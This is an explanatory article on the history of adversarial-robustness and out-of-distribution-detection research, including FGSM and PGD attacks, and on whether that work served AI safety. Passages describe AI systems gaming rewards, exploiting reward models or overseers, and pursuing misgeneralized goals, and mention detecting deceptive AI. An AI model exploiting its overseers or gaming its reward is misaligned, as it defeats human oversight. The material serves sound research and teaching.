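# How adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection became mainstream machine learning subfields, and whether their growth served AI safety

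## The two problems and the safety concern behind them

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the model's training data. Both are established subfields of machine learning with their own benchmarks and vocabulary, and both appear on AI safety researchers' lists of open problems. These researchers study how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. Much of the published work in the two subfields, though, is about image classifiers and does not consider such systems. Whether it helped with safety therefore depends on what the subfields measure and what the safety researchers were worried about.

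### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each label in a fixed set. It returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on numerical parameters θ, which the developers set by training. They choose a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. An algorithm then adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. Afterwards, the developers measure accuracy on test inputs that come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training.

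An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label they chose, and succeeded with every network and image they tried. Changes that a viewer could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data.

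Most later work fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damaging one:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size under some measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single number in the input. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Researchers pick ε small enough that the true label should stay the same.

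A linear model is enough to show why tiny changes can matter. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a certain photograph of a cat scores +2. The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.05. The best use of that budget is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, each by the full 0.05. Every such change pushes the score down by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and there are 10,000 of them:

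10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

The score drops from +2 to −3, and the classifier now labels the cat a dog. A budget just over 0.02 would have been enough to change the label. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.05, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05, a fortieth of the change the attacker needs.

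The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε and the average weight has size m, the score moves by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half were still labelled correctly, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size left none correct.

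For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. It gives the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, moves every input value by ε in that direction in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one undefended digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

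They also held that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but that claim is less well established than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that real images and their adversarial counterparts lie in different linear pieces of a network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The cat example shows that many small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain what happens in a deep network.

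### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard for defended models, defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Calculating this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run attacks and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

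The reported figure is therefore an upper bound. If a model labels 95 of 100 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 30 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 65%. A better attack might lower that to 40% or to zero, and a weak attack would have made the same model look excellent. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested, and for an explicit threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

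Croce and colleagues standardised part of this with a leaderboard that runs the same sequence of four attacks on every model, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of 98 models on the CIFAR-10 list has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

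Adversarial training is the best-studied way of raising robust accuracy. Developers train the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as one nested problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack from before, the worst allowed change to one training input. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked input instead of the original. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images and moves each one several small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulling it back inside the budget whenever it leaves. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The program then updates θ on the altered images and starts again, because the new parameters have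 new weak points. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven gradient computations, where normal training needs one.

If the worst-case loss in the formula is close to zero for an input, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on it. This guarantee covers only the perturbations in the formula, so it excludes a rotated photograph and may exclude a change slightly larger than ε. It also assumes that the attack found the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD gets about as close to that maximum as any gradient-based method, but they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

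### Out-of-distribution detection

The problem that OOD detection addresses can arise without an attacker. A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of animal will label a chest X-ray as one of the ten, because it has no other output. A detector adds a threshold and a score s(x), which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Inputs that score below the threshold go to a human or trigger a cautious fallback.

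The simplest score is the model's own confidence. Classifiers usually turn their raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability. It is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it picked. But real digits tended to score even higher, and detection requires only that difference.

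The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar inputs have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, there are six familiar-unfamiliar pairs. The detector ranks five of them correctly, all but the pair scored 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

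The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but a working system has to use one. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector above catches the unfamiliar input at 0.3 but misses the one at 0.7. At 0.75, it catches both but also flags the familiar input at 0.6. No threshold classifies all five inputs correctly. The AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones raises about fifty false alarms for each unfamiliar input it catches.

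Scores also depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses. Using maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes. For a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, they got 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blog posts, which read more like newspaper prose.

Checking a model's confidence does not reliably catch adversarial examples either, as the cat photograph shows. If softmax converts the score to a probability, the original score of +2 means 88% confidence in "cat", and the attacked score of −3 means 95% confidence in "dog". A detector that flags predictions below 90% confidence would flag the original photograph and accept the attacked one.

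Detecting a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it encounters in use, is separate from performing well under it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the categories stay the same, from semantic shift, where new categories appear. A car's vision system that was trained in sunshine and now operates in fog faces covariate shift, and it should still find the right answer. A car with a flawless detector can still be useless in fog, because the detector only makes it stop, and a model that handles fog well gains nothing from detecting it. If an animal appears that the system has no label for, every available answer is wrong and the system should abstain. The survey classes most detection research as work on semantic shift and counts adversarial examples as a form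 of covariate shift. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a later review, excludes methods for performing well under shift from its scope.

### The safety concern

One worry among safety researchers was that increasingly capable systems that act in the world may fail silently in new situations. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set two goals for a model given data unlike its training data: it often performs well, and "it knows when it is performing badly". Their examples include an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage. They added that safety checks often depend on trained models too, and can fail just as silently.

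Capability makes this worse, because an incompetent system tends to fail visibly in unfamiliar surroundings, while a competent one may carry on smoothly towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for cases where a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an undesired goal, even though the developers specified the right one in training. When the term was introduced, it was unclear how likely such failures were in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the empirical evidence as weak at the time, although distribution shift itself is very well documented. Two difficulties were that nobody could show conclusively which goal a system had learned, and that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a loss of competence.

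The other worry is that a system will exploit errors in the model that judges it. Developers cannot write down a formula for "a helpful answer" or "a clean office", so they may train a second network, a reward model, to predict human approval, and then train the system to score highly on it. Training searches for behaviour that scores highly, so if the reward model wrongly gives bad behaviour high scores, training will tend to find that behaviour. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explicitly compares an agent that maximises a learned objective to someone attacking a classifier, since both have an incentive to exploit a model's errors. An overseer, meaning any model that screens what a system does, can be exploited in the same way, either by the system or by a person who wants to misuse the system.

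The parallel has limits. An attacker in the standard formula must stay within ε of a natural input, but an agent optimising a reward has no such restriction. In the cat example, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 would move the score by 50 instead of 5. Some gaming also needs no adversarial example. Amodei and colleagues imagine developers who reward a cleaning robot for using cleaning supplies, because usage normally goes with clean floors, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. The reward measures usage accurately, but usage was the wrong thing to reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues therefore say that resistance to adversarial examples can address only part of the problem.

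### What a solution would have to deliver

To address the safety concern, robustness would have to extend beyond small changes to the input. Robustness to small changes is best read as progress on a precondition. Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, and Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

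An overseer would also have to withstand a persistent search for its failures. If it catches 99% of bad actions and each attempt is independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through. Rare failures are also hard to find by ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. This is one reason to test systems with adversarial attacks even where no human attacker is likely.

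A detector would need to catch nearly all dangerous cases, including those caused by shifts that nobody picked in advance, with few false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many alarms stop heeding them. A high AUROC for telling one set of photographs from another is at best indirect evidence that a detector responds to danger, because a strange input can be harmless and a system can pursue a wrong goal on inputs that look entirely ordinary. An alarm is also of little use without something safe to do next. Amodei and colleagues noted that a system may not have time to ask a human, and would then need a cautious policy to fall back on.

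Finally, developers would have to be willing to use the result. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the benchmark. A company might accept a 3.5-point loss for a system under regular attack, but it seems less likely to accept a 17.5-point loss to guard against a failure it has not yet seen.

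## What research agendas and papers said the work was for

AI safety agendas did not start either subfield. Computer security researchers were publishing on attacks against spam filters by 2004, and engineers were working on unfamiliar inputs in the 1990s. The first widely supported agenda, backed by an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, appeared in 2015, more than a year after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Agendas could still have changed why people did the work or which version of the problem they chose, and the documents give some evidence on whether they did. But the documents record only what authors chose to tell readers, so the absence of advanced AI from a paper is weak evidence of what its authors cared about.

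### Attackers and unfamiliar inputs before deep learning

A spammer who knows that a filter reacts to certain words can misspell them. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a game. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the lowest-penalty way past the filter, and the filter's designers try to anticipate it. Later security work often focused on what real attackers were doing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) singles out a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, which spammers were already using.

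Battista Biggio and colleagues came closest to the later research on neural networks. In 2013, a few months before Szegedy and colleagues' paper, they used gradients to find changes that would get a malicious PDF file past a detector. Their attacker could add material to the file but not delete any, because deleting might break the malicious code. They based this limit on a real attacker's needs, while later papers based theirs, ε, on what a viewer might notice. Gilmer and colleagues, drawing on a review by Biggio and Fabio Roli, report that the newer literature mostly developed without close ties to this security research.

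Work on unfamiliar inputs has a separate history. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-reading machine should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and handing the input to a person carries a loss of d. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being right, answering carries an average loss of 1 − p, so the machine should refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than d. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a human check, d is 0.1, and the machine should refuse whenever it is less than 90% sure. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 detector applies the same kind of threshold to a network's softmax output instead of the true probability.

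Chow's rule suits ambiguous inputs, such as a smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8, but it assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. In 1994, Christopher Bishop addressed inputs that differ altogether from the training data. He estimated how densely the training examples lay around a new input and distrusted the network's output where they were sparse. His example was a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines, and he was motivated by companies' reluctance to use neural networks when nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use. Amodei and colleagues raised the same worry about silent failure 22 years later, but extended it to powerful agents. In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined open-set recognition, in which some inputs belong to classes that were absent from the classifier's training data.

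### Reasons in the founding papers

Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a puzzle about neural networks, alongside a finding about whether single units in a network carry meaning. Gilmer and colleagues note that the early observations were not motivated by security.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain adversarial examples, and they also trained networks on them to reduce ordinary errors. Small changes to a picture leave its true label the same, so a program can score a model without anyone looking at the altered pictures. According to a later paper by Gilmer, Goodfellow and others, the 2014 team intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

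In 2017, Mądry and colleagues gave a security motive for their work, citing self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They were concerned about people attacking such products, not about how highly capable AI would behave. They described robustness against a well-defined class of attackers as a step towards fully resistant models.

Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper gave deep-learning researchers their standard baseline for OOD detection, are the exception. They mentioned medical diagnosis, but they also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out about four months earlier, and described knowing when a model is wrong as a matter of great concern to AI safety. This interest in safety probably went beyond a token citation, since Hendrycks went on to lead the 2021 safety agenda. Bishop had already described the detection problem in 1994, but *Concrete Problems*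 may have helped restart work on it for deep networks.

### Realistic attackers

By 2018, security had become a common reason for publishing defences against adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues quote one paper that called these inputs a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They reviewed well over fifty defence papers to see whether the problem studied matched that concern. Nearly all used the standard rules, in which an attacker is given a randomly chosen input and can change it by at most ε.

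Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television. A malware author can write any program that still does its damage. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case in which an attacker needs an altered input to be indistinguishable from a given original, and found no compelling one. Perhaps the most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly to make a self-driving car misread it. They pointed out that a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

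An attacker may succeed just by submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on such inputs. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, this attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the most robust model, which has an error rate of 6.4%, and 200 against the best ordinary model, which has an error rate of 0.5%.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit intact, the model's robust accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle often fooled the model too, with a median of six tries.

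Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument in the same paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. Simple gradient attacks find errors very predictably, even though those errors make up a tiny part of the space of possible images. He also defended research on small changes to inputs as basic research that might help security later.

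The review covers defences with a stated security purpose, so it doesn't show how many authors had advanced AI in mind. Its criticism still applies to the safety concern, because an agent that exploits a reward model, like the thief with the phone, is not limited to perturbations within ε. If researchers had followed the advice to study less restricted attackers in order to protect phones and spam filters, they would also have moved closer to the problem that worried safety researchers.

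In 2022, the purpose of the field was still in question. In his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Nicholas Carlini offered three possible aims: general-purpose robustness, robustness against the worst-case attack, and robustness against practical attacks. On one slide he asked, "Who even is the adversary here?" Next to practical attacks he wrote "we still have a chance!", and he called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. He did not mention advanced AI in any of these aims, although general-purpose robustness is broad enough to include it and he had co-written a safety agenda the year before.

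### What the agendas asked for

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the programme behind the 2015 open letter. It divided technical work on robustness into verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure those requirements are the right ones), security against manipulation, and human control over a running system.

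Russell and colleagues discussed distribution shift under validity, though they did not use the term "distribution shift". A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and it guarantees nothing where φ is false. For a trained model, φ usually includes the assumption that new data resemble the training data. For the long term, they asked how a system's learned versions of human concepts would generalise "in radically new contexts", and said little work existed on this question. They suggested anomaly detection for a different purpose, to help contain an AI system that might cause harm if it had free access to the world. On security, they discussed software bugs and the use of machine learning to catch intruders. They did not mention adversarial examples.

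"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists distributional shift as one of five problems, alongside harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend), oversight that is impractical to give often, and safe exploration. The paper is about accidents, so it mentions deliberate attackers only under security, in a closing list of related topics. Adversarial examples do come up in the main text, where the section on reward hacking warns that a learned reward function may be vulnerable to them and suggests adversarial training as one of many partial remedies.

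On distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for abilities that a detector of unfamiliar inputs may not provide, even if it has a high AUROC. The paper proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then checking whether its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech. It also called for models that can estimate their own error rate on new data without labels, and agents that respond sensibly once they recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

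They also explained why the existing statistical tools fell short. One of these is importance weighting, which makes each training example count in proportion to

p\*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀(x) is the probability of the input in training and p\*(x) its probability in use. Suppose 1% of a car's training images show fog, but half the images it meets in use do. Each foggy training image then counts 50 times over. With 10,000 training images, half the total weight rests on 100 of them, so the result depends heavily on which 100 they happen to be. If no training image shows fog, there is nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new setting, so it can itself cause a silent failure. They acknowledged a sizable earlier literature on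 distributional shift and much less on side effects and reward hacking.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published its machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in 2016. The agenda is explicitly about systems far more capable than those of the time. Two of its eight problems are close to OOD detection. One is how a system could notice that its training data leave the right classification open, and then consult a person. The other is how to form concepts that exclude very unusual examples, so that a system told to produce something does not produce a freak case that merely passes the classifier. The first of these in particular differs from most OOD detection, because training data can leave a question open even about an input that looks familiar.

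*AI Safety Gridworlds*, from Ortega, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), included adversaries among its main safety problems. It tests agents in small simulated worlds where the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers actually want. A failure is a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if they agree and the agent still fails. The paper lists both distributional shift and adversaries under robustness. Its adversary, however, hides a reward in one of two boxes, which has little in common with altering the pixels of a photograph.

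In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers added a third heading, assurance, for monitoring and controlling systems in operation. Under robustness they listed distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration, and called for systems that stay within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks them. Many papers on adversarial examples were already appearing by then, which suggests that safety researchers took the topic up from machine learning.

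Not everyone at DeepMind presented robustness as preparation for advanced AI. DeepMind (2019) described adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and remove bugs. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, introduced an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli by comparing AI development to bridge building, where builders do not leave safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". On this view, robustness needs no separate safety motive because it is part of building any system properly.

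By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues treated both subjects as established fields and tried to redirect them. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, they asked robustness researchers to rely less on small perturbations and to study visible changes, attacks the defender has not seen before, and attackers who can query a model but not inspect it. They noted that malware can succeed without resembling any harmless program. They also suggested combining adversarial robustness with robustness to rare natural events.

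"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for anomaly detectors that work on real problems such as intrusions, malware and biosafety, and that help people tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. It said that existing detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise. The reasons it gave for its research agenda were mostly immediate concerns, such as road accidents, the 2010 stock market crash and evasion of malware detectors. But it defined ML safety as having an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", and it mentioned people who might use AI to help develop novel weapons.

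### Motives unsaid, absent or lost

A year later, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a fuller account on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a series called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wrote that the 2021 agenda addressed academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then discussed many of the same problems, giving existential risk as the reason to work on them.

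Proponents of adversarial robustness research argued that it was needed because one AI system might exploit errors in another's model of human values. They defended the use of images by arguing that gradient attacks are strongest there, which lets researchers practise against powerful optimisers. They also said the work helps to build a community of safety researchers. Among the objections they listed were that most research used particular kinds of image perturbation and that little of it seemed to transfer to text. The same proponents hoped anomaly detection would provide a "watchdog" that would notice rogue or deceptive AI systems early enough for people to act.

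The post by Hendrycks and Woodside is direct evidence that Hendrycks had a motive that the 2021 agenda did not fully state. It doesn't show what motivated his three co-authors, who did not write the post, let alone everyone else in the two subfields. Hendrycks and Woodside were also writing for readers who already cared about existential risk, which gave them a reason to stress it. The agenda's omission may have brought in researchers who would otherwise have ignored it, but a student who took up robustness after reading about malware and stop signs would probably have had little reason to prefer the versions of the problem that matter for reward models.

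Much of the earlier work shows no sign of a motive beyond its stated one. Chow wanted machines to read characters with fewer serious mistakes, Bishop wanted industry to be able to trust neural networks, and Biggio was concerned with malware. These lines of research did not begin as AI safety projects, and if they help with advanced AI, they do so as a side effect of work on other problems.

Some motives were lost. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that solving the toy problem would help with others, but Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions essentially optimise the toy metric directly and do not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Researchers kept using the metric after the reason for choosing it had weakened. That reason concerned machine learning in general, so its loss has little bearing on advanced AI.

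Research on OOD detection referred explicitly to AI safety from the start, but the meaning of "AI safety" has sometimes changed since. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for connecting the two subjects only by informal analogy, and they set out mathematical links instead. The safety issues they cover are security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which they mean wider access to AI research. One of their links concerns data pruning, which selects a smaller training set so that researchers with little computing power can train good models. They treat it as the reverse of correcting for a biased sample. They acknowledge that many other safety issues exist, but none of their four categories is specifically about a capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

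## How many papers were published, and on what

Counts of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to about 45,000, mainly because the people counting define AI safety differently. Research on adversarial examples is easier to count because its papers use the same technical term and cite the same few founding works.

### Adversarial examples and OOD detection

By November 2019, Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers to adversarial examples linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers on the subject. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the unfiltered list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, so it grew by an average of at most about 180 papers a month between those dates.

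A research group at Waseda University in Japan has continued the list with a program that picks out new preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). The program scores each word in a paper by how often it occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. The group trained a logistic regression on Carlini's entries to turn these scores into a probability that the paper belongs on the list, and it keeps every paper with a probability of at least 40%. By 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month.

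The faster pace is weak evidence of growth, because the continuation also covers neighbouring subjects. Many of its entries are about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, or about attackers who tamper with training data. A few seem to have little to do with adversarial examples, such as a paper on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which the classifier gave a score of 71%. The classifier's AUROC on papers held back from training is 0.998, but that doesn't measure how many unrelated papers clear the 40% threshold. The two lists together have about 16,500 entries.

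There seems to be no comparable count for OOD detection. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a new detection method, puts the number of publications that refer to OOD detection at more than 15,000 since 2021. That figure counts mentions, so it would include a medical imaging paper that names OOD detection once as future work, whereas Carlini's list is meant for papers about adversarial examples. We therefore can't tell from the two totals which subfield is larger, even though they look similar.

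### Robustness compared with other agenda items

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, compared robustness with interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability researchers try to explain how models work internally. In reward learning, a system infers its objective from people. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had built a map of science that groups papers into clusters based on citations between them.

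They first found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a safety keyword, such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. The method finds papers that use different words but cite the same work. It also picks up irrelevant papers, so the share of relevant papers in each sample is needed to correct the totals.

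| Area | Papers in the clusters | Estimated relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | about 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | about 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | about 2,500 to 2,900 |

The last column is the size of each cluster multiplied by its sampled share of relevant papers, which has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reward learning has a range because Toner and Acharya give two different shares for two of its clusters. One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, makes up 72% of the robustness total.

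"Relevant" here describes a paper's subject, regardless of its authors' motives. Toner and Acharya thought that much of the reward learning work was done for reasons other than AI safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They also included work on robots that learn by copying a demonstration, though they considered it borderline because it often does little to capture what people want. For adversarial examples, they judged 96% of the largest cluster relevant, but a paper could qualify by attacking an image classifier even if its authors had no concern for advanced AI.

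The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017, while papers on reward learning were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s. The two most cited robustness papers are by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is in a different cluster, along with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Since the map groups papers by citation, this suggests that researchers on adversarial examples cited one another much more than they cited the safety agenda, which fits the subfield's origin outside the safety agendas.

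The clusters provide very little information about OOD detection. Toner and Acharya defined robustness to include how models handle data unlike their training data, but they left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the term across much of machine learning. None of their robustness keywords named OOD or anomaly detection, and none of the eight clusters was about OOD detection, so their search could have missed a large OOD literature.

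The eight clusters together contained less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in AI clusters. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems. Paper counts alone can't test this, because nobody knows what those researchers would otherwise have studied.

### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, counted far more. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of AI research, and growth of 312% over the period. ETO trained a classifier to find anything commonly linked to AI safety, security and related concerns, and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

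In ETO's newer figures, 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 had American authors. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all. In its earlier figures, American organisations accounted for 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The two six-year periods overlap by five years, and American output grew over the later one, so the American count should not have fallen. ETO's data or method probably changed, so comparing the two totals would not show a reliable trend.

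For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) collected 2,666 papers in November 2023 from two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and another 117 by following references from influential papers. They removed papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI or that applied only to one narrow use, then sorted the remaining 383 into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group was noise and outliers. Adversarial attacks were the sixth largest, and data whose distribution changes over time was the seventh. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward.

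Adversarial examples therefore dominate the robustness clusters of 2022 but make up only a small part of this review. The two results are compatible because Toner and Acharya would count a paper about image perturbations that never mentioned a need for safe AI, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would exclude it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also split OOD detection between categories, giving Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector as an example of work on noise and outliers but putting other work on OOD inputs under changing distributions.

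### Two classifications of conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at annual peer-reviewed conferences. In 2026, one project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three of the largest, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on the title and abstract, the model assigned each paper to AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 1.0% in 2022 (48) and 8.3% in 2026 (999, not counting NeurIPS, which has yet to take place).

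*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. It examines whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, so it covers a wider range of conferences: the same three, AAAI (a general AI conference), three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. A language model picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, including doubtful ones. A second pass dropped papers in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

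The two classifications show almost the same growth in safety's share of papers, from 1.5% in both in 2023 to 4.2% and 4.0% in 2024. They differ more on what the safety papers were about.

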